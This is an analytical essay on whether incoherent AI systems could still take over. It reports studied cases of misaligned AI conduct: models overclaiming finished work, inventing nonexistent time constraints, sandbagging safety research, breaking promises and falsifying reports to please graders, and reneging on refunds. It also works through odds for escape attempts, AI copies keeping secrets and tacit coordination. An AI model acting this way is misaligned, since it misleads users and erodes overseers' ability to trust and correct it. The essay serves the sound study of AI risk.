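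Andon Labs later released a second version that covers a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, partly by dishonest means, such as promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it. Its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Its behavior looks like a plan because it chose different methods in different situations to serve one goal, but Andon Labs had supplied that goal. If Claude kept hoarding money after being put in charge of a food bank, that would be evidence of a goal of its own.

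In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would keep to a goal stated in their instructions when their environment pushed them towards a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All the models drifted to some degree, and the drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns in their own record as it got longer.

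Drift of this kind also looks like a habit. If researchers clear the agent's history, an agent that was repeating its earlier behavior should return to its instructions, while one that had adopted the competing goal should still pursue it. Under either explanation, drift is awkward for takeover stories, because an agent with a secret goal has no written instruction to return to. The goal would have to survive in the model's network or in notes that nobody else reads.

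### A key that opens nothing

All of these tests measure only an agent's behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tried to look inside an agent to find out what it believed about its surroundings. They used a task simple enough that they could calculate the best move at every step. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a map of a square grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to maze-like.

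The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always chose an optimal move on open grids, but did so only 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the problem rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids. In one version, the key opened a door that blocked the way, so fetching it was an instrumental goal. In the others, the key was useless.

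| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model handled the instrumental goal perfectly. But it also picked up some keys that it had no use for, and in the version without a door, 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The difference in success between the last two rows could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of what it has read about games. Its pursuit of keys would then be a habit, and a good test would be to replace the key with an object that has no such associations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more than 100 training sequences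 in over 250 unfamiliar environments and also point to the influence of salient features.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got about 70% to 75% of the squares right. They were imprecise about walls but placed the model and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal based on an inaccurate representation of the grid.

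This is a promising way to tell confusion from a lack of purpose, but the figure calls for cautious interpretation. There are only four possible moves, so a random mistake would often fit the reconstructed map too. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall, which suggests that the reconstruction misses some of the model's information about the grid. And the researchers changed the model's choices only when they altered the internal activity in every layer of the network at once.

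The researchers could also read a little of the model's plan. Just before the model made its first move, they could predict that move 66% of the time. Before it started reasoning, they could predict its first five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the model planned ahead to some extent, but either its plans were short or the researchers couldn't read most of what they contained.

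The model did much worse when the researchers revealed squares of the grid only as it came near them. It retraced its steps for no reason and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far stronger model, did the same. Both focused on the next step and took little account of where they had been. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on such problems, which seems more likely than a lack of interest in the goal. But an AI plotting a takeover would face the same difficulty, because it couldn't see its whole situation and would have to remember what it had already tried.

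### Does the model serve the user or the grader?

The best evidence that models keep an aim across situations concerns reward seeking, which means acting to get high marks from whatever grades the model in training. Reward seeking is hard to detect because a reward seeker and an obedient model act the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

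The team, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and training manuals. One set described OpenAI's automatic grader as favouring one style of code and users as favouring another. The other set reversed these preferences. The team trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. An obedient model should follow the users in both cases, while a reward seeker should follow the grader.

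An earlier version of the experiment failed because it described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with opposing wishes removes this ambiguity. The researchers also preferred training to stating the grader's wishes in a prompt, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one run GPT-5.5 did so, and wrote the code the way users wanted it.

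Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that developed the model's abilities without any safety training. The style choices were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. In disagreements that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

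The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

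For the questions of style, Højmark and colleagues compared rates by their log-odds, because moving a rate from 89% to 99% is a bigger change than moving it from 50% to 60%. If *r* is the rate, then

log-odds(*r*) = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

On this scale, the gap between the two columns is about 0.75 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. In one run, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as a serious failure, but reasoned that its marks would probably depend on the code passing its tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

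The late snapshot's rate of breaking promises fell from 87% to 9% because of a belief about the grader, which wouldn't happen if this were a simple habit. The snapshot was adapting its behaviour to a goal, so by the test of the Leeds traveller this looks like a plan. The same goal also influenced its choice of quotation marks, so it carried over between situations.

But the plan seems to be short-term. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. A thousand copies of it would each want high reward on their own task and wouldn't need to share any project. A schemer would also follow the grader, so this experiment can't distinguish it from a model that wants reward for its own sake. Convincing the model that nobody will ever grade or retrain it again might help tell them apart, because a schemer would then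 no longer have a reason to please graders.

The evidence for the trend also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This is a reason not to assume that all models become reward seekers, but it is hard to say how strong a reason. The original team had to revise their method and documents extensively to get reliable results, and they caution that a negative result on a new model may only reflect a poor set-up.

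Whether a model cheats is a poor guide to whether it seeks reward. Alexander Meinke separates the two in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). One AI learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. This was cheating in a sense, but the AI had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward while behaving exactly as its developers hoped, if it considers cheating but does the work properly because it predicts that the grader would notice.

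Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, illustrate the difference. Redwood's training on programming tasks had led both to cheat by editing the test files. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it grew only from 2 to 15. The second model's cheating may have been closer to the boat's habit, although documents about OpenAI's grader may also have had less effect on a model from another company.

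### Why one strategy might spread

If reward seeking does grow during training, there should be a reason. One way to look for it is to treat training as a kind of selection. A model makes many attempts at a task, the grader rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track how a trait spreads in this way. In its simplest form,

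change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is how much of the trait an attempt shows, *w* is how strongly training favours that attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to go together.

Suppose 20 out of 100 attempts at a maths problem include some thought about the grader. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the other 80 succeed 40% of the time. If training copies attempts in proportion to their success, the share that include such thoughts rises from 20% to about 27%. The increase is the covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding (0.032) divided by the average success rate (0.44). The share would rise by the same amount if thinking about the grader contributed nothing and only accompanied better work, which biologists call hitchhiking.

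The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait between generations. To remove this term, the researchers measured patterns of activity at one layer of a language model and trained only the later layers. Over 20 rounds of training on school mathematics, the equation accurately accounted for how the patterns became more or less common. This supports using the equation to track such changes, though a pattern of activity is much simpler than a goal.

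Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure the pressures that make traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in every situation, such as seeking reward.

An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, split evenly between kinds of task. In 20% of its attempts at each kind, it uses a habit specific to that kind, and in 1% it works out what the grader wants. Both approaches always succeed. With ten kinds of task, the model makes 1,000 attempts at each, so each habit gets 200 rewards, while working out what the grader wants gets 100 across all ten. With a thousand kinds, each habit gets only 2 rewards, but working out what the grader wants still gets 100.

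*Physics of RL*, a post about an earlier toy model, also concludes that reward seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. One reader pointed out that this happens only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others, and the same condition applies to the example above. If rewarding a model for pleasing the grader in chess doesn't make it more likely to try to please the grader on tax returns, the general strategy loses its advantage.

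Training on a great variety of tasks is a more concrete source of coherence than money pumps, because developers already do it. But variety alone doesn't favour seeking reward over doing what the user asks, since both work equally well whenever the grader judges correctly. Seeking reward does better where the grader makes mistakes. Even there, the argument doesn't require the model to plan beyond the current task, as it would have to in a takeover plot.

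### Worse work on safety research

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matching tasks presented as research to make AI more capable. The model didn't mention that it was doing worse on the safety tasks. At first sight, this resembles a scene from *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on safety research.

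Noise should affect both kinds of task equally, so the gap is evidence of a stable tendency, though not of a plot. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, which some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, might well raise. A learned aversion would be enough to explain this, and Zhou and Ackerman's models also wrote worse essays for harmful causes. Researchers could compare safety tasks that nobody would object to with objectionable tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Poor work on the objectionable tasks would suggest an aversion, while poor work on whatever would tighten human control over AI would make a plot more likely.

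### A mixture of motives

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down what had gone wrong. Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they checked had changed, and the model presented the leftover code as a feature.

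Greenblatt thinks the models try to look successful, but he doesn't think they have a coherent goal of deceiving anyone. In his view, most of this behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, helped along by something like motivated reasoning. He blames graders that can't properly check difficult work and so reward work that looks good.

Some of his observations do suggest habits. When he asked a model whether it had completed the instructions, it usually admitted immediately that it hadn't, which would be unlikely if it were trying to hide the fact. Mentioning a budget or a deadline gave it an excuse to stop. But the models also adapted when he got in their way. When he gave them a checklist to complete before finishing, they skipped steps. When he had another AI review the work, they cited time constraints that didn't exist. When he made them state that the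 work was complete before they could stop, they sometimes did so falsely. An agent that finds a new way out each time somebody blocks the last one is behaving a little like the traveller's agent booking a bus to Leeds.

Greenblatt's evidence is one person's experience, mostly with two models and on unusually hard tasks, and he says he is often guessing at causes. He thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on comparable tasks, though he expected them to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

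Greenblatt's account is compatible with the o3 experiment. He studied finished products from Anthropic, while Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished OpenAI snapshots that had received no safety training, and wanting high marks could be one of several motives. Their method could also test how much that motive matters. Researchers could train one copy of Claude on documents saying that graders give top marks for admitting that work is unfinished, and another on documents saying that graders prefer a confident report. If both copies kept overselling their work, habit would be the better explanation. If the first became candid and the second didn't, Claude would be adjusting its honesty to what graders reward. A small difference between the copies would fit Greenblatt's account of mixed motives.

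## Could an incoherent AI still take over?

An AI with a jumble of motives wastes some of its effort, but a powerful AI may have plenty to spare. Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this in the essay that introduced the hot-mess theory. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. One of his critics on LessWrong applied this formula to the classic arguments about AI risk, and thought they would still work with "intelligence" replaced by "intelligence times coherence".

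### Capability times coherence

Suppose one AI has a raw capability of 100 and a coherence of 0.5, while another has a raw capability of 10 and a coherence of 0.9. Their effective capabilities are

100 × 0.5 = 50 and 10 × 0.9 = 9

The messier AI is more than five times as effective, and the tidier one would overtake it only if the messier one's coherence fell below 0.09. When raw capability doubles, effective capability falls only if coherence drops by more than half. The hot-mess theory leaves open how fast coherence falls, so it is compatible with AIs that get messier and more effective every year. Sohl-Dickstein recognised this and wanted researchers to measure effective capability directly.

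Estimates of an AI's power already reflect its incoherence to some extent. METR's time horizons, for example, count a task only if the model finishes it, so any lapses already lower the score. Lowering such an estimate again because the AI is incoherent counts the same weakness twice. Gwern, who wrote the story about Clippy, raised this problem in a comment on the essay.

The product also leaves out the harm that wasted effort can do. If 60% of an AI's copies push towards a goal and 40% push equally hard against it, the net effort towards the goal is only 20% of the total. But effort that does nothing for the AI's goals can still hurt people, as when one of the yeast company's copies destroyed the safe cultures. A single number also can't show how well an AI will do at a particular plan, because some plans fail after one lapse and others need only one lucky attempt.

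### People and amoebas

Gwern's main objection was that the essay relied on a false premise, that an agent can harm another only if it is more coherent. To show this, Gwern restated the essay's argument from an amoeba's point of view. Humans are cleverer than amoebas but much less consistent, so an amoeba could conclude that humans are no threat. Yet people routinely kill amoebas with soap and bleach, sometimes on purpose and often without noticing.

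Gwern also compared powerful agents to a growing insurance company. Suppose the cost of each policy typically varies by $1,000 and the policies are independent. With 100 policies, the total typically varies by $10,000, and with 10,000 policies it varies by $100,000. Relative to the size of the business, the variation is a tenth as large, but a bad year costs far more. Similarly, a more powerful AI might make proportionally smaller errors and still do more damage with its worst ones.

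*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay. The comment does refute the idea that a powerful but incoherent system is harmless, but Sohl-Dickstein hadn't claimed that. He still expected accidents, and he later said that losing control of a collection of hot messes was worryingly plausible.

Takeover requires lasting control, so gorillas are a better comparison than amoebas. People kill amoebas but don't govern them, and Gwern points out that amoebas live wherever people do, and probably inside them. In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader remarks that humans sabotage themselves and still control the earth, including the fate of gorillas. Humans didn't need a common goal to gain this control. Loggers, poachers and conservationists want different things,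 and gorillas can't influence which of them prevails.

But gorillas could never have retrained people or switched them off, so an AI starts out in a weaker position than people did. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes between causing problems in an assigned job, escaping human control, and taking over, which requires the AI to outcompete humans. An AI doesn't need much coherence to cause problems in its job. Redwood Research also expects companies to give capable AIs wide access and little supervision for the sake of productivity, so an AI may get a good deal of power without plotting to. This resembles Christiano's story, in which people lose control without any central plotter.

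An incoherent AI that took over might have trouble keeping control. If its lapses gave people a 10% chance of regaining control every year, it would have only about a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. But people might become weaker over time. If their yearly chance started at 10% and halved every year, as they forgot how to run farms and power stations, the AI would have about an 81% chance of never losing control. An AI could be careless for a very long time without losing control if it were far stronger than people, but not if it were only slightly stronger.

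### Keeping a secret and getting lucky

Suppose a plot fails if any of 100 copies reveals it, and each copy has an independent 99% chance of keeping the secret. The chance that they all keep it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 1,000 copies, the chance of success is about one in 23,000. For an even chance, each copy could leak only about once in 1,400 plots. With the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, each could leak only about once in 430,000.

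Now suppose an AI makes 100 attempts to break out of a company's network, each with an independent 1% chance of success, and needs to succeed only once. Its chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The attempts don't need a common purpose. One copy might be trying to get more computing power, another might be trying to finish a report, and a third might be acting as if it were in a game. Their chance of success is the same as that of 100 copies with a single plan, as long as nobody fixes the network after the early failures.

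A single copy of an AI can spoil a takeover plot by revealing it or acting too early. Gathering money depends more on what the copies do on average, and releasing a dangerous virus may take only one success. Incoherence therefore protects better against a conspiracy among many copies than against a catastrophe that needs only one success.

A leak spoils a plot only if someone believes it. If staff dismiss 19 out of 20 leaks as the usual nonsense, each copy's chance of giving the plot away falls from 1% to 0.05%. A 1,000-copy plot's chance of surviving then rises from one in 23,000 to about 61%.

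On the other hand, 99% may be too generous if people keep asking questions. A researcher who studies how models keep secrets described training a model to deny knowing something, such as the result of the 2024 US election. The researcher guessed that getting the truth out of it would still not be too hard, and saw no reason to expect smarter models to be much better at hiding it.

### Can copies correct each other?

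Unreliable copies of an AI can make a reliable group if they check each other's work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong will usually fail after about a hundred.

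The team gave every move to a separate agent, which saw only the instructions, the previous move and the current position. They asked for the same move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of completing *s* moves without an error is

(1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)*ᵏ*)⁻*ˢ*

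For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The team used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had an error rate far below 1%, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake using a lead of three. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes.

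This is a good reason not to assume that incoherent parts make an incoherent whole. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and every move had a right answer. AIs plotting a takeover would have to work out a strategy themselves and agree on a goal. If most of them agreed, voting could keep them to the plan when a few drifted from it.

Voting wouldn't help the copies keep the plan secret, because a copy that loses a vote can still tell a human. It would make secrecy harder, since more copies would have to know about the plan. If three copies voted on each of 100 jobs, 300 copies could leak it, and the chance that they all kept quiet would fall from 37% to about 5%.

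### Copies that fail together

Voting also works badly when copies make the same mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues had evidence that this was rare in their puzzle, since in two runs on 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong both times. Very long or badly formatted answers tended to come from confused agents that made errors on the same moves, so they still threw those answers out. The voting took 18 rounds on one move.

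*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a simple formula for shared errors. Let ρ be the share of cases in which all copies succeed or fail together. Then

group's error rate = (1 − ρ) × rate with independent errors + ρ × one copy's rate

If three copies each err 1% of the time and decide by majority, the group errs about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent. If all three share half of their errors, the group errs about 0.5% of the time, so voting only halves the error rate. The paper overestimates how well voting works when errors are correlated. It concludes that 11 agents with a 5% error rate could meet a standard of 3.4 errors per million with a correlation of up to 0.99, but its own formula gives an error rate of nearly 5% at that correlation.

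Real models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

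*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes random errors from errors that models share. When the same model repeated a rough numerical estimate, its answers varied almost independently around their average. But the averages were often wrong, and different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Averaging 30 agents typically removed only 1% to 2% of a single agent's error. This fits the finding of Hägele and colleagues that combining attempts reduces variance but not bias. If copies of an AI voted on what to do, random variations in their choices would largely cancel out, but any unwanted tendency they shared would remain.

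Shared behaviour makes some plans easier and others harder. The same formula, with all copies doing the same thing in a share ρ of cases, gives these chances:

| Plan | Independent copies | Half of cases shared | All cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies all keep a secret | 37% | 68% | 99% |
| 1,000 copies all keep a secret | 0.004% | 50% | 99% |
| At least one of 100 attempts at 1% succeeds | 63% | 32% | 1% |

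Multiplying 0.99 by itself a thousand times therefore greatly exaggerates how hard a conspiracy would be if the copies are nearly identical and in similar situations. Copies of one model start out identical, but their situations differ because each has its own task and has read different messages.

Copies may also coordinate without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games such as one where players try to pick the same option as an unseen partner. People manage this by choosing something that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 from the numbers up to 100. The models often matched or beat people, and models from the same family did especially well because their answers varied less. AIs planning a takeover might settle on the first of January if they had to choose a date without communicating.

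The models seemed to succeed more by being alike than by working out what their partners would do. Their advantage over people was greatest when they only had to pick an option, and it shrank when the researchers asked them to coordinate with a partner or guess its choice. Reasoning for longer didn't help OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which often reasoned its way to choosing the first item on a list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. These results give little support to Mowshowitz's expectation that copies will coordinate almost perfectly by reasoning about each other, although he was writing about more advanced AI.

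### Would people notice in time?

Sohl-Dickstein took some comfort from the idea that incoherence would be "obvious at every stage of development". This is plausible for an AI that often makes mistakes, as the second yeast company's did.

An AI that rarely makes mistakes but does an enormous amount of work can cause more dangerous incidents than a less reliable one, and testing is less likely to reveal the problem. Suppose an early model does something dangerous once in 100 uses, and people use it 1,000 times. That causes about ten incidents, and a test of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly reveal the problem. If a later model does it once in a million uses but people use it a billion times, there will be about 1,000 incidents, and the same test would most likely find nothing.

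Researchers can partly make up for this by extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely each of many requests is to produce a harmful reply. If *F* is the share of requests whose risk is below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests has a risk above it is 1 − *Fⁿ*. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers could reliably forecast this chance for the other 70%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) made similar forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the initial test.

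Both methods assume that new requests resemble those in the test. That is reasonable when an assistant answers the same sorts of question every day, but not when an AI gets its first real chance to seize its company's computers. Amodei similarly argues that, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances, a problem that arises in training may not appear in tests or small-scale use.

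A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay added that a very coherent AI could pretend to be less coherent. If false test reports are common and usually innocent, a report that an AI falsifies to protect a plot could pass for another innocent error.

Early warnings also help only if people act on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Everyone could see that these agents were unreliable, but people kept giving agents more work. An accident is easier to excuse than an attempted coup, because the developer can usually fix the fault that caused it and carry on.

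### Do training and markets favour coherent AI?

The critic who multiplied intelligence by coherence also argued that developers are training AI to have a lot of both, since an incoherent AI would struggle in the marketplace and perhaps even in training. On this view, the AIs people use would be coherent enough to be dangerous.

Sohl-Dickstein offered some support for this himself. He suggested that evolution might explain why his raters found living creatures more coherent than machine-learning models, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He thought something similar might apply to institutions, and suggested checking whether longer-lasting ones were more coherent.

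But selecting for effective agents isn't quite the same as selecting for coherent ones. A customer choosing between the two AIs at the start of this section would buy the one that scores 50, although it is much less coherent than the one that scores 9. Developers can improve a product by raising either its raw capability or its coherence, and until recently capability seems to have been easier to raise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) compared 15 models released over 24 months and found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability, with little difference between the leading companies. METR's more recent time horizons show that agents have since become much better at finishing long tasks.

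Another commenter in effect added a commercial motive to Byrnes's argument from long plans. An AI must be coherent to carry out long and varied tasks, so developers who want AI to do such work are seeking coherence, even if they don't call it that.

The argument is strong for coherence within a task. A researcher in a related discussion accepted that a valuable AI must pursue goals over long periods and resist people who try to trick it into abandoning them, for instance by emptying its bank account. But the researcher doubted that it would also need to be good at hiding an agenda, which it had never practised, or at holding out against someone with full control over it. Customers pay for an agent that finishes their work, not for one whose copies all keep the same secret from them.

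### Could an AI make itself coherent?

An AI might also reduce its own incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their behaviour and make it more coherent, and wondered whether people do this when they form organisations with a mission. A reader of his essay expected this to be easier for AI than for humans, because engineers design AI systems and can change them, while human brains evolved and are very hard to alter.

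One sceptic replied, in effect, that becoming capable and becoming coherent take different kinds of work. People who want to get things done earn money, make powerful friends and take courses, while those who want to be more coherent go on long walks and think about what they really want. Some spend their lives on this and accomplish nothing else. An AI that learned its habits long before it could reflect on them might find them just as hard to reconcile. Someone else objected that this made coherence sound harder than it is, because it mostly means not working against your own goals, which successful people manage most of the time.

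A powerful AI might not bother to make itself more coherent. Another commenter imagined two agents, one more intelligent but less coherent than the other. If the difference in intelligence is large enough, the less coherent agent can permanently disempower the other without becoming more coherent, and may prefer to spend its time on whatever it wants. The more open-ended an AI's goals, the more it would gain from becoming coherent first, so an AI that wanted to fill space with paperclips would have more reason to do so than one that wanted a quiet life.

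Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence started to rise together, it would be a sign that his theory was failing, and people should worry that AI might develop the scarier kind of misalignment, in which it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Whether the two already rise together depends on how coherence is measured. Graham and colleagues showed that larger models can contradict themselves less while their error-incoherence rises. Amodei says that long-term coherence increases as AI systems become more capable, because they need it for longer tasks. METR's results also suggest this increase, but only for assigned goals.

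Anyone watching for this sign would have to test groups of AIs as well as single models. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, gpt-4.1-mini was no more consistent at the end than at the beginning, and the improvement came from the voting. If an AI could organise its own copies in this way, the group might become much more coherent while each copy's score stayed the same.
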